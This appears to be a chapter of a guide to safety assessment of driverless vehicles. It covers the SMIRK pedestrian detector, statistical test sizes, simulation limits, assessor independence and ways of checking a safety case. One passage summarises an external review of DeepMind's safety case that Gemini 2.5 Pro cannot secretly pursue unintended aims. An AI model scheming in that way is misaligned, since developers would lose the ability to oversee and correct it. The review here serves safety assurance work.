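Companies rarely publish this kind of evidence. The fullest public example is SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to its detector and published the software, the data and all 34 items of evidence.

They chose a very easy ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a straightforward country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright. Their hazard analysis found two dangers, missing a pedestrian and braking for one who isn't there. They judged that a driver could often compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking but could do nothing about false braking. The detector may therefore miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres but may produce only one false detection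 per 1,000 images. A driverless taxi could not use the 7 per cent limit, because it has no driver to compensate for a missed pedestrian.

The simulator supplied eight human figures. Each moved through 616 scripted runs while a virtual camera took ten pictures a second. Three figures went into the development data, two into the internal test data and three into the verification data. Engineers from a firm that had not helped build the detector carried out the verification.

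The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the design included an anomaly detector, a second network that reconstructs the part of the picture containing the supposed pedestrian. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object does not resemble the training data, and the system then does not brake for it.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
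| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets all its requirements. An assessor should question the last row of the results table, which applies a limit of 3 per cent to sequences with repeated misses, while the written requirement allows only 1 per cent. With the anomaly detector, the component meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit.

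The anomaly detector also raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of a construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. If he appeared within 50 metres about as often as each of the other two figures, the system missed him in more than 8 per cent of those images, which is over the limit. The published analysis closely examines children, described as the most troublesome group, but not the worker.

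The anomaly detector was trained on three figures in ordinary clothes, so it probably rejected the worker because he was dressed differently. Once it rejected an object, it rejected that object in every later image. A safety mechanism therefore caused something close to what Koopman and Widen feared about construction workers in yellow.

Tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. The team reduced 2,430 possible combinations of conditions to 25 pedestrian scenarios that included every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes in the remaining scenarios.

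The team also reports other weaknesses. The complete component missed 226 of 1,031 pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. All the pedestrians had the same simulated radar signature, and judging how realistic it was would take a sensor expert. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Such worries help explain why the literature has so few similar cases.

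### Driving models without a separate detector

In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, observed that such a system has no separate software units to assess. An engineer might find a group of neurons that responds to pedestrians, but the next round of training could rearrange it completely. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end systems.

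Some newer models process language as well as images. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) bases reusable safety arguments on one of these, SimLingo. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and builds part of a safety argument about steering commands that arrive too late. It finds the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for this purpose. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which concerns whether a model's objectives match what people intend.

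That study also separates the model supplier's assurance work from the car maker's. This division is a serious practical problem for anyone using AMLAS. If the supplier won't disclose its training data, the car maker cannot write a proper data generation log, and an assessor cannot tell whether the test scenes were also in the training set.

Without a detector to test, the developer has to test what the car does. For example, the car might be required to start slowing at least 25 metres before a pedestrian in its path. Recorded video is much less useful for this than for testing a detector, because it can't show what the camera would have seen if the car had steered differently. The developer therefore needs a track, a road or a simulator that responds to the car.

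The car could also brake for the wrong reason. If it brakes correctly at 500 marked crossings, it may have learned to respond to the stripes rather than the pedestrians, and it would then fail to brake for someone crossing elsewhere. Repeating the tests without the pedestrian, and again without the stripes, would show whether this had happened. A separately programmed obstacle detector that can override the network would add protection, and the developer could assess it under ISO 26262 in the usual way.

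### How many trials without a failure are enough

Suppose the taxi company wants to show that its detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. It tests the detector on n independent encounters and sees no misses. If the true miss rate were r, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − r)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the run must be long enough that this chance is at most 5 per cent:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

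The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small rates ln(1 − r) is close to −r. The company therefore needs about 3/r encounters, or 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000. If its test plan allows one miss, it needs about 47,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. The US rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its own rate was lower. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Nobody can do this before release, so the safety case for a new taxi has to rest largely on events more frequent than deaths and on argument.

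The calculation depends on the encounters being independent. The taxi company's detector missed 24 pedestrians in 40,000 encounters, or 0.6 in 1,000. If the encounters were independent, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.84 in 1,000, which is within its limit of one. But suppose it recorded them in 400 drives of 100 encounters each. Encounters on the same drive share the same light, streets and weather, so their results tend to agree. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the 40,000 encounters carry about as much information as 3,700 independent ones. The upper confidence bound then rises to roughly 1.8 in 1,000, which is too high to support the company's claim.

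The verification data for SMIRK's pedestrian detector contained 208,884 images, but they came from 1,848 scripted runs of only three pedestrian figures. The sample size for predicting how the detector would treat a new kind of pedestrian is therefore arguably three. Even perfect results on all three would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the detector fails on fewer than 63 per cent of kinds of pedestrian.

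A change of ODD also invalidates the calculation, because the result holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 5 per cent of the company's 30,000 clean encounters took place at night. Those 1,500 encounters support a limit of only one miss in 500 for night driving. If the company then moves the taxis to a mainly night-time service, it can no longer claim a limit of one in 10,000. Retraining the detector creates the same problem.

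An assessor should refuse a success rate reported on its own. Shinde and colleagues propose a suitable minimum for their own measure of fallback performance: the lower confidence bound, the part of the operational design domain (ODD) covered, the definition of failure and the sample size. For a detector, the developer should also state how many separate drives, places and days the sample came from.

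### What simulation can add

Driving 275 million miles in a simulator is feasible, but it doesn't substitute for driving them on the road, because it measures only how often the taxi fails in the simulator. The simulator's designers decide how often children run out from behind parked cars, and if they forget jointed buses, the taxi will never meet one in simulation. An error in the simulated camera affects every mile in the same way, so driving more simulated miles doesn't reduce the error.

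Borg and colleagues ran into this limit because their simulated road contained only scripted objects, so the detector was tested on almost no variety of non-pedestrian objects. A real road would have included animals, bins, posters and shadows without anyone having to add them. SMIRK never braked for the simulated cones and cubes, but this is weak evidence that it would not brake for a deer.

Simulation is much better at finding failures than at estimating how common they are. Engineers can repeat a scene too dangerous to stage on a road, such as a child in front of a fast car, thousands of times with slight changes in speed or light. They can also see whether a detector error leads to a collision or the rest of the system prevents it. A failure in a realistic scene is a reason to fix the taxi, however rare the scene may be.

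Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to show that the simulator represents the real operating environment well enough. They name tyre friction and sensor noise as particularly hard to simulate, and note that simulators often neglect reflections that confuse laser sensors. Connecting the real sensors or computer to the simulation can help with some of these problems. The developer should also record the simulator's settings so that others can repeat the tests.

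The taxi company could check its simulator by staging 50 scenes with dummies on a test track and recreating them in software. It would decide beforehand how large a difference to accept, then compare the distances at which the detector first found each dummy on the track and in simulation. If the detector finds a dummy in low sun at 40 metres in simulation but at 20 on the track, the company can't use its simulated results for low sun. Close agreement would justify using the simulator for similar scenes, but not for snow or anything else the track tests left out.

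## Choosing an assessor who is independent and competent

One of the limits in SMIRK's results table was looser than the written requirement. An assessor needs to understand the measurements to notice a discrepancy like that, and needs enough independence from the developer to record it as a finding. The developer's own staff may lack that independence, while outsiders may need months to learn how the system works.

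### Who may assess

| Assessor | What it can see | Who pays | What its verdict is worth in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own engineers | Everything, including failed tests and abandoned designs | The developer, through salaries | No separate status; it supports the company's own declaration |
| A separate department | Everything, if management grants access | The developer, through salaries | The same |
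| A customer, or experts it brings in | What the purchase contract opens to it | Usually the customer | Whatever the contract provides, such as a right to refuse delivery |
| A commercial assessor | What the developer agrees to show | Usually the developer | A private opinion, unless a law or contract asks for one |
| An accredited certification body | What the certification scheme requires | Usually the developer | A certificate, with legal effect only where a law or contract gives it one |
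| A technical service | What the approval rules require | Usually the developer | Advice to a government authority, which decides |

Customers have the strongest commercial reason to want to learn about safety problems early. In 2022 the Canadian grocer Loblaw had outside experts examine Gatik, whose driverless lorries carry goods between distribution centres and shops, for three months, according to FreightWaves' *Third-party validation*. The taxi company may have no customer who can require such an assessment, since its passengers can't demand to see a safety case. A city, an airport or an insurer could require one instead.

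A commercial assessor can also look at subjects that a standard leaves out. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, even though UL 4600 does not cover the work of remote staff.

*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) recommends that the assessor be independent of both the developer and the authority. The assessor runs the tests and advises the authority, which makes the decision. Under the UN's vehicle rules, such an assessor is called a "technical service". The same study observed that in the United States one party often acted as both applicant and assessor.

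Any of these reports may become evidence after a crash, and one full of findings that the company ignored could hurt the company more than having no report.

### Grades of independence

ISO 26262 gives each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that this level determines both how rigorous the work and how independent the checks must be. The grades of independence run from I0 to I3. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a machine-translated article on the 2018 edition, defines them, and Kugler Maag's *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018* explains when the final assessment needs each one.

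| Grade | Who does the check | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The check is advisable; if it happens, someone other than the author does it | Final assessment at ASIL B |
| I1 | The check is compulsory; someone other than the author does it | Some reviews of individual documents |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior | Final assessment at ASIL C |
| I3 | Someone independent in management, resources and authority over release | Final assessment at ASIL D |

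ASIL A requires no final assessment. The taxi will almost certainly have requirements at ASIL D, because there is no driver to correct a sudden steering fault at speed. Its assessor must therefore come from another department or another company.

A safety department that is separate on the organisation chart may still fall short of I3. It lacks independence in resources if the head of engineering can cut its staff, and in release authority if the head of engineering can release the software over its objection. Kugler Maag adds that nobody may give instructions to an appointed assessor.

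The grades apply to three kinds of check with similar names. A confirmation review examines one document, such as the hazard analysis. A functional safety audit examines whether the company followed the required processes. A functional safety assessment judges whether the safety measures are suitable and effective, and can use the results of the other two. A developer that advertises a successful "audit" under ISO 26262 may have shown only that it followed the required processes.

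UL 4600 also accepts an employee as the independent assessor, but ISO 26262 requires more independence when the danger is greater and specifies which powers must be separate. The taxi company could appoint one assessor for both standards if that person meets I3 and can judge the technical substance of the whole safety case, including the parts unrelated to electronic faults.

The company should appoint the assessor early. ISO 26262 requires planning for the assessment to begin no later than system-level development, and the assessment then proceeds alongside the engineering. An assessor who arrives six weeks before launch can still find a bad requirement, but by then the company has trained and tested a detector to meet it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 on management, contains an example agenda for an ASIL D assessment, which the company can compare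 with each candidate's proposed work.

### What accreditation adds

The standard ISO/IEC 17020 covers bodies that carry out inspections, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes or services. The scope text in *prEN ISO/IEC 17065*, a catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, defines such certification as a third-party activity. The taxi company's own safety department therefore can't certify the taxi under ISO/IEC 17065, although it could seek accreditation as an inspection body. A revision of ISO/IEC 17065 reached its final draft in 2026.

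A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 was published on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* from UKAS, the British accreditation body. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* explains that the new edition replaces inspection body Types A, B and C with Type A and Type non-A. For some time, a developer may receive offers that use either set of labels.

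NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body, explains the difference between Type A and non-A inspection bodies. A Type A body may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the item it inspects, or a competing item, and may not belong to a company that does. A body also cannot be Type A if it and such a company have common owners, have those owners' appointees on both boards, or share a layer of management, unless the link cannot influence the result. A non-A body must keep inspection separate from its other work, and the same person may not design and inspect the same item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it.

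The same body can be Type A for some inspections and non-A for others, so the developer should ask which type applies to this job.

Both types of inspection body must watch for threats to their impartiality, including those from their staff's relationships, and show how they deal with them. They must also make legally enforceable commitments to protect the client's information, and hold insurance or reserves in proportion to their potential liabilities. They may not pay inspectors in a way that influences the results. The developer can still choose the inspection body and pay for its work.

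Accreditation is also weaker evidence of technical knowledge than one might expect. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, UL (2018) noted that these ISO/IEC standards generally leave each assessment body to set the specific competence requirements for its own staff. The accreditation body then checks whether the assessment body meets the standard, including its requirements on competence. A firm accredited to inspect lifts may manage its inspectors very well and still employ nobody who has trained a neural network. The taxi company needs to check the scope of the accreditation and then ask about the assessors' technical knowledge.

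### The competence that learned components require

Under ISO/IEC 17020, inspectors need to understand the technology behind a product, how people use it, what defects can occur and how much a departure from normal use matters. For the taxi's pedestrian detector, this means knowing how the company collected and labelled its images, how the fleet operates, how detectors fail, and the consequences of failing to detect a pedestrian when the car is travelling at 35 miles per hour. Few people know all of this well, so a team is more realistic, provided its members read each other's findings.

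The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) asks regulators to check whether "competent and qualified independent auditors" have passed the safety case. It provides yes/no boxes but no test of competence, so officials who use it will have to supply their own.

Statistics should be part of that test. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes to stop it. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", the assessor couldn't tell how many were missed dangers. They show mathematically that even deliberately cautious use of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions about the software.

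Suppose that only 100 of the 50,000 decisions called for an intervention. A monitor that missed two of those dangers would have a miss rate of 2 per cent, and one that missed four would have a miss rate of 4 per cent. With four errors in total, overall accuracy is 99.992 per cent in both cases. A competent assessor would ask for missed dangers and false alarms to be reported separately, and for the number of dangerous situations in the log.

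The assessor also has to ask how the wrong decisions were identified. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation, and the result depends on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved.

The taxi company can test candidates before showing them anything confidential, for example by giving them the public SMIRK package for two days and asking for written findings. A good candidate should notice the mismatched limits and the problem with the construction worker, not just check that all 34 documents are present.

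### The dispute over outside assessors

The main argument for using an external assessor is to avoid conflicts of interest. Even an internal assessor with an independent manager may own shares in the company, have friends on the engineering team, and know that a delay could lead to job losses.

UL made a broader case for third-party assessment in its comments on NIST's draft conformity assessment guidance for federal agencies. It objected that NIST described a supplier's own declaration as "trade-friendly" while questioning the cost and efficiency of third-party assessment. UL wanted agencies to base the choice on how high the risk is, how much impartiality matters, whether the industry has a record of compliance, and whether penalties are severe enough to deter violations. It accepted that third parties have no market where a supplier's declaration gives regulators and buyers enough assurance.

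The comments came from UL LLC, a for-profit company that sells assessments. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that UL LLC is separate from the non-profit organisation that issues UL 4600, although as of 2021 it was a member of the panel that votes on the standard. Developers don't have to hire it. Its commercial interest is a reason to discount its complaint about NIST's tone, but the questions are still useful. For a driverless taxi, the answers suggest using an outside assessor, because the risk is high and the industry's record is short.

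One objection to using an outside assessor is the cost. An outsider has to learn a complicated system before finding subtle faults in it, and the developer's engineers have to stop work to explain it. The developer pays for the time of both, and has to pay again when the software changes.

Confidentiality is harder to protect because few assessors have the necessary expertise. According to FreightWaves, TÜV SÜD and Edge Case Research both reviewed Gatik and Outrider, which makes driverless tractors for freight yards. TÜV SÜD has also audited Waymo, and Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, hired it to audit its safety management system in 2024. An experienced assessor who sees a developer's safety case is therefore likely to work for a rival too. Confidentiality agreements can stop an assessor from sharing documents, but not from remembering a clever design. But an assessor who has seen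 several safety cases will recognise a weak argument sooner than one who has seen only the developer's own.

Developers also buy outside assessments to win customers. Gatik's head of safety innovation told FreightWaves that third-party data helps start conversations with customers who are unsure of the technology, and Outrider's head of safety said enterprise customers require outside validation. These are legitimate reasons, but they mean the developer is paying for a document it hopes to publish, and an assessor who wants more work knows which findings the client wants.

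For the taxi company, a reasonable compromise is to keep an internal assessor at grade I3 throughout development and hire outsiders to assess the most important claims, such as those about detecting pedestrians and behaving safely after a collision. The internal assessor can follow every software change at lower cost, and the outsiders can check whether that person has become complacent.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

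The best evidence on who should pay comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

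- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

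The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors at these plants falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants they had not been able to choose. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from better firms joining the scheme. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

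Gujarat's rules already included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. Yet the usual price of an audit was often below the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Similarly, a taxi company that receives a quote too low to cover the cost of reading its evidence has reason to suspect that the assessor won't read it all.

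Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Self-driving cars present the same basic conflict, since the developer usually chooses and pays the assessor. But a second team can measure smoke from the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers, while two honest experts can disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing. A large testing company may also have more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Gujarat. The experiment gives reason to distrust formal safeguards that nobody tests, but not to suppose that 29 per cent of safety case assessments are false. The public has no repeat checks from which to calculate a comparable figure for driverless vehicles.

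The researchers tested the new rules together, so they couldn't measure each rule's effect. They argue that the rules depend on each other. For example, if plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks the readings. There is therefore little reason to expect an 80 per cent improvement if a developer agrees a fixed fee but changes nothing else.

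A city or insurer could copy more of the design by keeping a list of qualified assessors, picking one for each developer, paying them from a common fund, and having a second team repeat a random selection of the checks. The taxi company can arrange the repeat checks by itself. A second team can recheck much of its evidence, such as the number of missed pedestrians in labelled recordings or stopping distances on a track.

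### Aurora's chief executive on the auditor's board

Aurora retained Edge Case, also known as Edge Case Research, in the first quarter of 2026 to audit its safety case. After three months, Edge Case announced that the safety case was well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained. It disclosed in the company description at the end of the announcement that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora also mentions the seat in Urmson's biography on its website.

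Edge Case says that, as a safeguard, Urmson is not involved in selecting specific projects and does not review or influence the content of reports. It also says that its own staff chose which parts of the safety case to evaluate.

These measures address the most direct ways of interfering, but not a board's ordinary powers, which usually include hiring the chief executive and approving the budget. An analyst who wants to write a harsh finding about Aurora knows that Urmson, the client's chief executive, helps oversee the analyst's employer, even if he never opens the report. The announcement doesn't specify who enforces the separation, or whether Urmson leaves the room when the board discusses Aurora's business.

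The Type A rules in ISO/IEC 17020 are a useful benchmark, although the announcement mentions no accreditation and the rule on boards concerns people appointed by common owners. The rules require the inspection body to show that such a link cannot influence the result. A statement that the director stays out of the work is a first step, but minutes showing when he withdrew, or a separate committee with authority over Aurora's contract, would be evidence.

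Edge Case had also worked on UL 4600 and on the Uber ATG framework, which Aurora now owns. That experience makes it unusually well qualified to understand Aurora's argument, but may also make it slower to question assumptions it has accepted before.

None of this shows that the audit reached a wrong conclusion, and Edge Case did disclose the board seat. TÜV SÜD's 2024 audit is little help in checking that conclusion because it examined Aurora's safety management system, and a company can have sound procedures but a weak safety case. An assessor without ties to either company could repeat a random sample of Edge Case's work and publish how often their findings matched.

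### Questions before signing

The taxi company should put these questions to a prospective assessor in writing and keep the answers with the safety case:

- Which named people will do the work, and which of them have built or tested a learned component? The experts at the sales meeting may not be the ones who read the evidence.
- Has anyone at your firm advised us, our suppliers or our competitors on design, and on what?
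- Does anyone connected with our company own part of yours, sit on its board or have a say in its budget? If so, who enforces the separation?
- What accreditation do you hold, under which edition, for what scope, and as which type for this job?
- How much of your income would come from us, including other contracts?
- Is the fee fixed in advance and payable whatever you find?
- Who chooses the samples, and will the report state what we declined to show you?
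- How do you check labels and raw recordings, as opposed to our summary of them?
- May another assessor repeat a random part of your work?
- Who approves the press release, and can you correct us in public if we overstate your verdict?
- When did you last tell a paying client that it did not conform, and did that client hire you again?

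## Carrying out an independent assessment

After the taxi company and its assessor sign a contract, the assessor writes a plan. *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), by the ISA Working Group, a British group on independent safety assurance, explains how to write one for any safety case.

The assessment plan has to match the effort to the risk, but the assessor can't rely on the safety case's own estimate of that risk. If a serious error has made the developer think the risk is tiny, an assessor who accepts that estimate will do a light check and probably miss the error. The assessor should instead judge how likely the safety case is to contain dangerous mistakes and the worst harm the taxi could do. A long record of similar projects is only partly reassuring, because the guidance warns that experienced teams make mistakes through complacency, as inexperienced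 teams do through unfamiliarity.

The plan also sets dates for receiving documents and names a senior person the assessor can approach if the project's managers ignore a serious concern.

### Agreeing on the scope and version

The assessor first confirms the company's record of what is being assessed. The assessor may comment on drafts of the safety case, but the verdict applies only to the final version.

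One developer may have several safety cases. Kodiak, which makes driverless lorries, prepares a separate one for each operating environment, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Its lorries in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region, use the same core system that it plans to use on motorways, but an assessment of the Permian safety case would not cover motorway driving.

Vague terms make a safety case harder to assess independently. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's published safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found no definition of "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion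 from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on the model's release.

The taxi company could easily leave similar gaps. Its safety case might not say whether "collision" includes brushing a cyclist's handlebar, how long the case remains valid, or what would end its validity early. The assessor needs these answers in writing before reading the argument, because a developer under pressure may later choose whichever meaning is easier to defend.

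### Checking the argument

Developers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. In the Claims, Argument, Evidence (CAE) notation, lines connect each claim to the smaller claims or evidence that support it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is similar but uses goals and strategies. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* cautions that GSN offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

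ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the international standard for the structure of assurance cases. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case but may concern another property, such as security. It has a top-level claim, a systematic argument for that claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions the argument rests on. The standard specifies which parts a case must contain and how they connect, but not how good the evidence must be, so a safety case could satisfy it and still depend on badly labelled recordings.

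For each step in the diagram, the assessor checks whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the larger one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a CAE device called a side claim, which states why a step in the argument is justified. Suppose the taxi company claims that the taxi can find anyone near it after a collision because its cameras and radar both work. The side claim would be that the cameras and radar together cover every place where a person could be. Writing this down makes it easy to notice that they don't cover the space underneath the car.

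In the DeepMind review, two people each checked every step in one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. They attached their doubts to the diagram so other reviewers could see which claims each doubt affected.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes comparing a developer's argument with safety cases that others have already reviewed, then assessing the quality of the evidence. One of its reference cases is the Open Autonomy Safety Case, a framework published by Edge Case. The comparison can quickly find missing topics, but not topics that the framework also lacks. This matters most when the developer has used the same framework. Torc (2025), a developer of driverless lorries, announced that it would align its safety case with Edge Case's framework and have Edge Case assess it.

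A good feature of Torc's plan, however, is that Edge Case will assess the structure of the safety case and the criteria for sufficient evidence before it assesses the completed evidence. A developer that has already agreed on what counts as enough evidence will find it harder to lower the requirement after a disappointing test.

### Looking for reasons a claim could be false

People who expect a claim to be true tend to notice the evidence that supports it and explain away the rest. Writing a safety case encourages this confirmation bias because the aim is to show that a system is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to write. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some common objections to safety cases but consider this one credible.

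An assessor can counter the bias by looking for defeaters, which are conditions that could make a claim false even if all the evidence is accurate. For each claim, the assessor identifies possible defeaters and checks for signs of them. The developer has to show that the defeater does not apply, or change the system or the safety case. The assessor can also build a counter-case, a structured argument that the taxi is *not* acceptably safe, and see how far the available evidence supports it.

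DeepMind's argument depended on the premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. They found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code.

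These examples weaken the premise but don't refute it. Both were accidents, so although they show that ordinary controls can miss a damaging change, they don't show that the controls would miss a deliberate one. The Knight Capital loss was also less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, the reviewers checked DeepMind's support for part of this premise, which it had labelled "threat modelling and examples", and found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

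The search for defeaters also changes how strongly a successful test supports a claim. A test supports a claim only to the extent that it would probably have gone differently if the claim were false. If the taxi company runs 500 tests of its response to a collision, always with a remote operator ready to answer, the results would look the same whether or not the taxi behaves dangerously when nobody answers. The tests therefore do not support a claim about unanswered calls. Two of the DeepMind reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally in this way. They found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but they had no direct use for the results.

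Outside reviewers have biases too, and one confident colleague can sway a whole team. The DeepMind reviewers each read the safety case alone and noted their concerns before the structured work began. The exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show how many more problems the structured steps found than six careful readers would have found without them.

### Choosing which claims to examine

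Suppose the taxi's safety case contains 600 detailed claims and the assessor has time to examine 50 of them properly. If 5 per cent of the claims are unsound and the assessor chooses at random, the chance of missing every unsound claim is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8 per cent. If only 2 per cent are unsound, it is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364, or about 36 per cent. (The formula treats the safety case as very large. For exactly 600 claims the figures are 7 and 35 per cent.) To reduce the chance to 5 per cent, the assessor would have to examine 59 claims in the first situation and 149 in the second.

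These figures hold only if the assessor recognises every unsound claim they examine. If the assessor recognises only half of them, the chance of missing them all rises from 8 to 28 per cent. At that rate, skimming 100 claims is no better than examining 50 thoroughly.

Random sampling also treats all claims as equally important. If the only unsound claim is the one about moving after a collision, a random sample of 50 will miss it 92 per cent of the time.

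The assessor can do better by looking first where mistakes are likely or would cause serious harm. Learned components deserve attention on both grounds. So do parts reused from an earlier vehicle, since the ISA Working Group warns that developers may not fully understand how such parts behave. Suppose 100 of the 600 claims look risky, including 8 of the 12 unsound ones. If the assessor examines 40 of these 100 and 10 of the other 500, choosing at random within each group, the chance of missing all 12 falls from 35 per cent to about 1 per cent.

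The improvement depends on how well the assessor judges which claims are risky. If all 12 unsound claims are among the 500 that looked harmless, the chance of missing them rises to 78 per cent. The assessor should therefore always choose some claims at random from that group. The company should not learn which claims are in the sample until it has handed over its evidence for every claim, or its engineers will naturally tidy up the sampled claims first.

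An assessor who finds an unsound claim can also use it to decide what to check next. If the claim's evidence came from a faulty labelling tool, the assessor needs to check every other claim that relies on the tool, including those outside the sample.

The ISA Working Group considers selective coverage suitable for low-risk systems or modest variants of established ones. It considers full coverage typical for novel, complex or high-risk systems, which clearly include a first driverless taxi. If the budget allows only a sample, the assessor should at least check the structure of the whole argument and state in the report which claims nobody examined.

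### Following a claim to its evidence

Members of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, wrote a 21-page best practice on this part of the work, published on 14 October 2025 (AVSC, 2025). It provides principles, assessment criteria and examples for finding gaps and evaluating uncertainties. Beuse (2025) explains in *Guiding the Industry* that it concentrates on the lowest-level claims, the detailed and testable statements that rest directly on evidence, and that it works with either CAE or GSN. Beuse is the chief safety officer of Aurora, which contributed to the document, so companies that undergo these assessments also help write the criteria.

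*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Waymo that scores two kinds of support for each claim. Procedural support means the company has specified a process, and implementation support means it can show that it followed the process. For example, a manual for training remote operators would provide procedural support, while training records for the operators now on duty would provide implementation support. The method also rates the status of each piece of evidence separately. Schnelle and colleagues intend the results mainly for a company's own decisions about improvement and say the method isn't conclusive by itself.

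In this invented example, the assessor has chosen the claim that, after a collision, a taxi with a blocked sensor stays where it is until a remote operator has checked for people around it. The company cites 60 successful track tests, along with call records showing that operators answer in 12 seconds on average.

The assessor opens the original test logs instead of relying on the summary. In every test, engineers had covered the sensor completely with tape, and an operator was waiting for the call. The engineers had also used an older software version than the one under assessment.

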